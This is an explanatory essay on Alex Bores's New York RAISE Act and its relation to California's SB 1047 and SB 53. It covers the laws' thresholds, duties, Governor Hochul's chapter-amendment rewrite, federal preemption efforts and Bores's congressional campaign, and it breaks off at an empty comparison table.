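# Alex Bores's case for state frontier AI safety law, and how the RAISE Act relates to SB 1047 and SB 53

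## What are the RAISE Act, SB 1047 and SB 53?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety practices of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's legislature passed two related bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, the milder SB 53, in September 2025. All three measures respond to the fear that a developer might release a very powerful model even though it could help someone make a biological weapon, or do damage on that scale by itself.

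Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, has represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature, since January 2023. State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the upper house. Before joining the Assembly, Bores worked in technology for nearly a decade. He said in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he spent almost five years at the data-analysis company Palantir, where he started as a data scientist and ended up leading a large part of its government business. He then joined a couple of startups, and also earned a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning. An earlier law of his stopped employers from claiming inventions that their workers make in their own time. Bores copied it exactly from a California rule because companies dislike having to follow a different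 rule in each state, and the technology industry supported it.

### What a frontier AI safety law is

A frontier AI safety law puts duties on the developer of a model because of what the model might be able to do, regardless of how customers use it. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models, which these laws identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* cites an estimate of 10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which is about a tenth of the threshold.

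The threshold counts computing operations, even though the worry is about bioweapons, mostly because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, vary between companies and leave room for argument. Computing on this scale is also expensive, which keeps small firms out of the law's reach. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he deliberately chose a spending threshold of $100 million after critics complained that earlier bills would catch startups. He thought it would cover a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more. But computing is only an indirect measure of ability. A better-designed training run produces a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a small model built for one dangerous task may fall far below the threshold.

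Unlike the RAISE Act, most AI laws bind whoever puts AI to a particular use, whatever the size of the model. New York enacted ten AI-related laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). One makes advertisers disclose that a performer is synthetic. Others prohibit sexual deepfakes that depict child abuse, stop landlords from using algorithms to avoid competing on rents, and deal with state agencies' use of AI in hiring. The RAISE Act places no duties on a company that only licenses, hosts or builds on somebody else's model, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the final text by the law firm DWT.

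Bores sorts AI bills by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether they deal with the short or long term, and whether they concern a specific use or the model in general. By "short term" he means harms that are already here, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. "Long term" covers things that have not arrived yet or are only starting to. He said that most of his colleagues' bills are short-term and pessimistic, and that he placed RAISE in the long term because fewer legislators were working there. Judging by its text, RAISE is pessimistic and about models in general. Bores described himself, though, as bullish about AI in the short run and wary in the long run, and he has bills in several of the other categories, including one to encourage an industry standard for labelling where an image or recording came from.

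Some people think effort spent on long-term risks is misplaced. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that a bill covering only the most catastrophic harms leaves out the ones AI already causes, such as worker surveillance and the strain that data centres put on local power grids. Bores did not dispute that description, saying of the draft, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now." His answer amounts to a division of labour in which other laws deal with present harms. I see little wrong with that as far as it goes, since New York passed several laws on specific uses of AI in the same year as RAISE.

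### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported that developers would have had to be able to switch those models off. Wiener called these requirements "light touch" in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

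Most legislators agreed with him. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Opposition had grown in the Senate, and it had grown considerably more outside the legislature. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did two senior California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The actors Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill supported it.

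Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power, when the state should perhaps look at a system's actual risks. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the big ones or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He added that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also worried about innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

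If small models are the danger, SB 1047 was too narrow, and if the basic functions of large models are harmless, it was too broad. A law based on actual risks could in principle fix both problems, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. So he can't have considered that threshold disqualifying, however much weight he gave it in his veto message. His demand for evidence seems more lasting, because he acted on it.

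In the message, Newsom also conceded several points to Wiener. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security. He wrote that an approach by California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence and science.

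### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then commissioned a report on frontier AI from a working group of experts. The group supported making companies disclose more and having outsiders check them, calling transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare" (quoted by MultiState). In its final report, the group recommended third-party audits.

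Wiener came back with a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require the audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Bores and Gounardes welcomed SB 53 within hours of its signing. In the New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), they said the law showed that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible", and likened it to their own RAISE Act. Hochul soon pushed to make the RAISE Act much more like SB 53 than they wanted.

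### How RAISE came to have two texts

Bores began drafting soon after the veto of SB 1047, aware of the complaints against that bill. He introduced RAISE in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. Both houses passed it on 12 June. The Senate vote was 58–1, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 6953*.

In November 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bores's op-ed *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* listed four duties it would impose on the largest developers. They would have to write and publish a safety plan, follow it, disclose safety incidents, and refrain from releasing a model if their own tests found that it would unreasonably risk catastrophic harm. The attorney general could sue developers that failed to meet these duties. In interviews in spring 2025, Bores had also listed four provisions,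 but with an outside review of the safety plan and protection for whistleblowers instead of the duties to follow the plan and withhold dangerous models. The legislature removed the review and whistleblower provisions before the June vote. Bores's office explained that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct at issue in the whistleblower provision.

The definitions in this June 2025 bill matter for everything that follows. They come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025):

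- A **frontier model** is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. A model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation also counts, if the computing for it cost over $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities.
- A **large developer** is a company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models.
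- **Critical harm** is harm that a large developer's model causes or materially enables, and that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does damage worth $1 billion or more. It has to come about in one of two ways: through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
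- A **safety incident** is a known case of critical harm, or an event such as the theft of a model or a failure of the controls on it that gives demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

Six months passed between the legislature's vote on the RAISE Act and Governor Hochul's signature. In New York, a passed bill can stay with the legislature until the governor asks for it, and Plural Policy's *S 6953* shows that this one reached Hochul only on 9 December. If she had not acted by the end of the year, the bill would have died without a formal veto. She signed it on 19 December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it.

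New Yorkers call that condition a chapter amendment, "chapter" being the state's word for a bill that has become law. The governor tells the legislature's leaders and the bill's sponsors what she would like changed, they negotiate in private, and she signs the original bill in return for a promise to pass a second one that amends it. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, and the two sides settle on $12,000. Once the governor signs the first bill, the limit is legally $2,000 until she signs the second. The deal is informal and not binding, though Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had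 failed. These amendments range from correcting a wrong section number to removing most of a bill's substance.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul first proposed replacing RAISE's text with one that repeated SB 53 almost word for word. For a while she treated this as her best offer. Bores and other legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in but lost others, including the ban on releasing unsafe models. In her signing memorandum, Hochul wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Bores took the result as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

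The procedure makes the record of that day confusing. The bill Hochul signed allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations and left enforcement to the attorney general. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describes fines of up to $3 million and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Those terms were part of the deal but were not in the text she had just signed. Readers therefore need to check which text any account of "the RAISE Act" describes.

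The second bill, S8828, passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird had given 19 March as the original act's start date, so on paper the June 2025 text was in force for eight days, even though both houses had already voted to repeal it. S8828 then moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

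The amended law, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one under the same name and number. It now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The definition sets no minimum cost and doesn't mention distillation. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. "Catastrophic risk" replaces "critical harm" and means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law keeps the safety plan but calls it a "frontier AI framework".

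## Why does Bores say states should regulate frontier AI developers?

Bores combines two arguments. The first is that the law must set a minimum for safety testing, because competition pushes even careful companies to cut back on testing. The second is that states should set that minimum, because Congress hasn't. One can accept the first argument and still think New York's legislature is the wrong place to act on it.

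### The race to cut testing

In his November 2025 op-ed, Bores imagined two developers. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of Company A's market. Company A then cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one.

This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Both might prefer that everyone test for six months, but A can't bring that about alone, because it loses customers while it is testing and B is selling. Once A matches B's three months, B loses its lead and has the same reason to cut again. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both companies removes B's advantage, so A can go back to six months without losing customers to B.

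The example works only if launching first is worth a lot, customers won't pay extra for a better-tested model, and testing delays the launch. A larger problem is that RAISE sets no minimum amount of testing. Bores summed up its requirements as "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it." Company B could write a plan with three months of testing, publish it, follow it and still launch first. The law would stop B from promising six months and doing three, and outsiders could see from the published plans that B planned less testing than A. The deployment ban in the June 2025 bill came closer to a common minimum, since it would have applied to both companies' models regardless of how long they had been tested. Hochul's amendments removed the ban, so the race argument now supports a stronger law than the one New York has.

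Bores offered little evidence that the race is already under way beyond saying that labs are shortening their timelines for safety evaluations. Most of his other evidence is about danger. He cited research in the journal Science on AI models helping non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens. He also cited an exercise in which MIT students without science backgrounds took under an hour with chatbots to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to acquire them. This is a reason to want testing, but it doesn't show that competition reduces it. The MIT exercise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because identifying a virus is an early step towards a weapon, and Bores didn't say how far the same students would have got in an hour with a search engine.

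The evidence that companies differ in how much they test is somewhat better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute. Only three of the seven firms in the index reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. That fits a market with a Company A and a Company B, but a single year's figures can't show that testing is shrinking.

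Two events in 2026 show that the slide from six months to one isn't inevitable, at least for companies at the top of the market that can withstand a delay. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Company A in Bores's example would have released both models. But OpenAI applied its own standards and could have decided differently, and it had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. SB 53 was also already in force, so the restraint may not have been entirely voluntary in either case.

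### The comparison with cybersecurity law

Bores thinks New York has already solved a similar problem. In 2017 the state set cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions, and the SHIELD Act of 2019 required any business that handles New Yorkers' information to keep it secure. He describes these rules as working much like RAISE. A company sets up a security programme, documents it and notifies the authorities of breaches, and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to protect consumers' data. Bores replied that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware" when answering those who say that regulation drives companies away.

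The duties are fairly similar, but regulators know much more about data breaches. Breaches are common, so a court can compare a defendant's precautions with what similar companies do and with what has gone wrong before. No such record exists for a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. A state can also fine one company for a breach and expect the next to be more careful, but when the harm is 100 deaths or more, a penalty comes too late, and almost all the benefit has to come from the planning.

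As evidence that the cybersecurity rules work, Bores cites the attorney general's successful lawsuits and settlements. These show that the state enforces the rules, but not that breaches became rarer, and some companies evidently kept cutting corners. Bores is probably right that RAISE won't drive the AI industry away, but Wall Street is weak evidence for this, because banks have many reasons to stay in New York, while many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California anyway. Those developers would be choosing whether to withhold a model from New Yorkers, and it's hard to see why they would, given that California has had similar rules since January 2026.

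### Why he wants states to go first

Bores says that states change their laws more readily than Congress does. In an autumn 2025 interview, Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he said that New York regularly lets laws expire, renews them and changes them. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. He thought federal lobbyists worried too much about state rules because they assumed states were as static as Congress. He called states "laboratories of democracy", an old phrase for the idea that each state can try a policy, drop it if it fails and pass it on to Congress if it works.

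The count is crude because it treats a minor local measure and a major statute alike. RAISE is a better test. Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, which would be a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He sent another in December and amended the published bill in May and June 2025. The law will take effect nearly two and a half years after the first draft, which is slow for a technology that changes this quickly. But in that time New York revised the text repeatedly, while Congress passed no frontier AI law.

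Bores also fears a repeat of social media, where legislators are trying to "graft on policies" 10 to 20 years after the fact. He said the report that Newsom commissioned had warned of a limited window before companies' practices become too ingrained to change. But legislators who act early have to guess. CSIS suggests that the June 2025 bill covered knowledge distillation because of the alarm over R1, a cheap and capable model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. The amended law omits that clause, which would have missed an equally dangerous small model built by another method. Bores could fairly reply that removing it is the kind of correction he had in mind.

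Bores wants the federal government to take over regulating frontier AI developers from the states. "I think I agree it should be done at the federal level," he said on The Cognitive Revolution in spring 2025, and he invited any member of Congress to take his bill and pass it there. He told Tech Brew that if RAISE were still the only standard in five or ten years, "I would say that's a failure."

### The patchwork objection

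Industry groups object that 50 states could write 50 different rules. Bores accepts that this would be bad if it lasted. He replied on The Cognitive Revolution that no state had yet passed a frontier AI law, so there was nothing to conflict with. He said legislators in about six states were already comparing notes in a group text, and that later states could copy whoever went first. He had done this himself with the law on employees' inventions, and had based other bills on Colorado's AI law.

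The first part of Bores's reply stopped applying in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. Bores then had a law to copy, but his bargaining with Hochul showed that he didn't want to. His two defences of state action are in tension, because states are useful as laboratories when they try different laws, but they can avoid a patchwork only by adopting the same one.

What the states have produced so far lies somewhere in between. The laws and bills that CSIS compared in mid-2026 share a basic design, in which a developer assesses catastrophic risks, acts to reduce them and publishes a safety plan. They differ on outside evaluation and on how quickly a developer must report an incident:

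| Measure | Status in mid-2026 | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclose whether used | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York RAISE, as amended | Signed, in force from 2027 | Disclose whether used | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved | Mandatory | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
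| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending | Disclose whether used | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Pending | Mandatory | Developer decides whether and how to report |

A developer can satisfy every state at once on these points, by hiring an evaluator to comply with Illinois's law and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours to comply with New York's. This is more work than following one law, but far easier than dealing with 50 incompatible ones.

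When states regulate AI developers, the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, because a company that trains one model for everyone can't easily make a separate version for Illinois. Voters in the other 49 states have no say in what the Illinois legislature decides. This seems a more serious complaint than the paperwork, and Bores's only answer is that Congress should legislate.

Illinois also gives some support to his argument that states serve as laboratories. California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation under pressure, but Illinois kept it, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 requires annual independent audits. The federal sponsors could not have learned much from the state laws' results, though, because SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months and RAISE had not taken effect. So far the states have given Congress useful drafts to work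 from, but they haven't shown which rules work.

OpenAI's position on state laws has become less clear. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company had asked California to toughen a law it once fought, and that its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to state-level lawmaking "reverse federalism". At the same time, super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with a candidate. Stan's explanation is that OpenAI cares more about who writes the rules than about which government enacts them.

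### Preemption and the federal government

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them without proposing a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI models for ten years. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, called this a "10-year regulatory vacuum". The ban would have left no standard at all, though its supporters had a fair point about the burden of differing rules, and Bores shares their preference for a single standard. Congress eventually dropped the proposal.

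President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a team of lawyers solely to fight state AI laws. It also shut states with "onerous" AI laws out of some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado, whose law Bores had used as a model, replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

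Bores was broadly right when he said in 2025 that the federal government was taking "no action on this front", but a year later the claim would need qualifying. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials briefly considered requiring a government review before release. Trump's June 2026 order made such reviews voluntary. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

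This is much more forceful than anything in RAISE, which no longer lets New York stop a release. But the administration did it by executive power, and the next president could drop it or use it quite differently. It also gives the public no safety plan to read. Bores's premise now holds only in the narrower sense that Congress still has not passed a law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

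In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for an annual independent audit. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets.

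Bores had invited Congress to adopt his bill, and this federal bill goes further than his. It would restore the outside review that New York's legislature removed, and it would let the government halt dangerous models, whereas the June 2025 bill relied on a duty not to release them. New York would lose most of RAISE in exchange. By Bores's own reasoning, that seems worthwhile, provided the federal bill passes with its duties intact.

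The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

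As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides RAISE, which is still due to take effect on 1 January. Democrats take control of the House that month, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let a state keep a law that protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. RAISE would be hard to judge because it has a short reporting deadline but no mandatory audit. A court might keep the deadline if it compared the laws clause by clause, but strike down all of RAISE if it compared them as a whole.

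### The campaign for Congress

Bores also ran for Congress, but lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, the Manhattan seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC funded in part by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him over the RAISE Act. Many of Bores's own donors worked in the AI industry, and Public First Action, a group that received $20 million from Anthropic, spent in his support. Outside spending passed $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

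The result doesn't show what voters think of frontier AI law, since Bores had said a year earlier that AI probably wouldn't rank near the top of his constituents' concerns. National polling supports him, though less strongly than he claims. He told Gioino that 80% of Americans want more AI regulation, while a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 found 65% saying that the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. He also described his opponents as a small part of Silicon Valley that wants no AI regulation at all. That is hard to reconcile with the request for mandatory federal rules from OpenAI, whose president was paying to defeat him.

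In September 2026 Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to get AI advocacy groups to agree on a minimum agenda. It had raised $10 million by then and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states ahead of the 2028 elections. Everyone who had approached it by the launch was a Democrat, though Bores said he would talk to anyone.

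## How did Bores set RAISE apart from SB 1047, and how close is it to SB 53?

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 that he had started from the public debate over SB 1047 and accepted probably 95% of the criticism. He said he then sent a draft to five or six major labs and asked for their red lines. He rewrote it, sent them a new version around December and published the bill in March 2025. He thought he had adopted about 90% of the industry's suggestions. He said the bill had been circulating since probably July or August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Newsom's reasons can only have influenced the later drafts.

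The 95% figure is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The New York State Senate's March 2025 print of the RAISE Act keeps most of SB 1047's structure, often in the same words. Both bills required a safety plan, an annual outside audit and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. Both protected whistleblowers and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Their lists of four kinds of safety incident are nearly identical. Bores accepted many criticisms of SB 1047's details, but not the criticism that a state shouldn't regulate models this way at all.

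### What he left out

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, including its training. Critics said this would harm open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. But the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. Bores still left it out of RAISE. MIT Technology Review, which saw his draft in January 2025, wrote that RAISE "avoids the fight entirely". Dropping the requirement was probably good tactics, but Bores gave up a safety measure over an objection that SB 1047 had already met.

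He also left out the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body that would have approved yearly updates to SB 1047's computing thresholds. MIT Technology Review gives no reason for this. Bores seems to have expected the legislature to make such updates, since he told The Cognitive Revolution he would happily swap in a better definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on one.

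The third omission was CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research. Bores's reason is again unclear, though New York needed a cluster less because it already had Empire AI, a research computing consortium. CalCompute can't have been the reason Newsom vetoed SB 1047, because the California Legislature included the plan in SB 53 and he signed it.

RAISE also left out some less famous provisions of SB 1047, and these omissions probably reduced the burden on companies more than the well-known ones. The omitted provisions would have made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, required a senior executive to sign a compliance statement every year, and let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages. SB 1047's duties also began before training, whereas most of RAISE's began before release.

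Bores also narrowed the harms covered. SB 1047 covered "mass casualties", $500 million in damage, and any other grave harm of comparable severity. RAISE covered only 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, called the second "automated crime". Bores said he would start using the phrase, and it later appeared in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

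One change from SB 1047 was only in the wording. MIT Technology Review noted that RAISE dropped the term "advanced persistent threat", which means a well-resourced attacker such as a foreign intelligence service. But the March text still required protection against "sophisticated actors", and Bores confirmed that he meant nation-states.

### The distillation clause

Bores's main addition was the clause on knowledge distillation, which he said was "largely in response to DeepSeek". DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model behind R1. A law limited to models costing over $100 million would not cover a cheap copy with similar abilities.

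Bores explained in May 2025 that a company becomes a large developer once it has spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. One ordinary frontier model is enough, because a model counts as one only if it costs more than $100 million to train. A company that distils other people's frontier models could also qualify with twenty models at just over $5 million each.

In the bill's March text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model regardless of its cost, and the $5 million figure was a condition for being a large developer. The New York State Senate's June 2025 print moved the figure into the definition of a distilled frontier model, where Bores had already said it was.

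The clause would still not have covered DeepSeek's V3, the model that inspired it. Bores said this was because o1, the OpenAI model V3 had learned from, fell short of 10^26 operations. A successor distilled from a frontier model would count, but at $6 million each, DeepSeek would have needed 17 of them to become a large developer. The clause makes more sense as a way to stop a rich company from building a range of models by distillation and keeping each one under the main threshold. That loophole is worth closing, but it is much smaller than the talk of DeepSeek suggests.

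### Open-weight models

Bores described RAISE as "agnostic" about whether a developer releases a model with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. He argued that companies say they want regulation based on risk in context, so it would be bizarre to ignore the context when a model is open. He also asked whether there is any capability that nobody should publish, such as the ability to produce powerful bioweapons. Anyone who says yes has accepted that some models should stay closed, and only has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish.

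Labenz objected that a neutral rule still burdens open developers more. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models openly, could train a model to refuse dangerous requests but couldn't stop a user from training the refusals away. He thought the bill might discourage Meta from releasing its next big model.

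This is a fair prediction, but the effect is unequal because publishing a model can carry more risk than selling access to it. That is the case if the model would help someone build a bioweapon and outsiders can easily remove its safeguards. Bores replied that no existing product came near the threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that he would change the law if it started to shut down open development.

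The legislature also made it harder to blame a developer for what a user does. The March text required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text required that the developer's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, that the misuse be a foreseeable and probable result of that conduct, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended law has no deployment ban, so a developer of open models can now publish its risk assessment and release the model anyway.

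### Did the changes answer Newsom?

RAISE's differences from SB 1047 mostly did not address Newsom's objections. He had objected to thresholds based on cost and computing, and RAISE kept both at the same level. He had also objected to strict standards for harmless uses of large models, but RAISE made no distinction between uses. A spokesperson for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and had opposed SB 1047, made a similar complaint to MIT Technology Review, saying that regulation should focus on specific applications. The distillation clause addressed a little of Newsom's concern about smaller models, but only for developers with $100 million to spend.

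By cutting duties and costs, Bores did more to address Newsom's concern about innovation than his objection about thresholds. In Bores's defence, Newsom didn't hold to the objection about thresholds either. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented SB 53 as good for both safety and innovation.

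### Audits and whistleblowers

In the same May interview, Bores called third-party audits "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core". The March text required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, show it unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report with limited redactions. Employees could warn the attorney general of a serious risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees.

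Bores acknowledged weaknesses in both provisions. Developers would choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor might go easy on a client. He compared the audits to SOC 2, a security review that big technology companies already require of their suppliers, and said he would watch for the problem. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower was at most $10,000 per employee, which he said was nothing compared with these companies' resources. He would have liked a much higher fine, but $10,000 was the standard figure in New York law.

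An intermediate print from the New York State Senate still contained both provisions, but the June 2025 bill contained neither. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but did not require them to publish those records.

The amended law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and to state, for each new model, how far they were involved. A developer that used none could say so and comply. The law also has no whistleblower section, so it is weaker than SB 53 on this point. Bores's office had said that existing labour law already provided most or all of the same protection. Yet in May Bores had said the section added only protection for people who report a catastrophic risk that isn't illegal. If his office was right, the section would have changed very little, even though Bores considered it a core provision.

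### Hochul's rewrite

Bores welcomed SB 53 in September 2025 as a companion to RAISE. In December Hochul proposed replacing his text with a near copy of SB 53, and she largely succeeded. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk, safety incidents, frontier models and large developers in the same words as the California law, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York legislature also copied some of California's findings.

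The differences between the two laws reflect the compromise. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York requires a safety plan to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York also sets a higher maximum fine for repeat violations and creates an office that can write rules.

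| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
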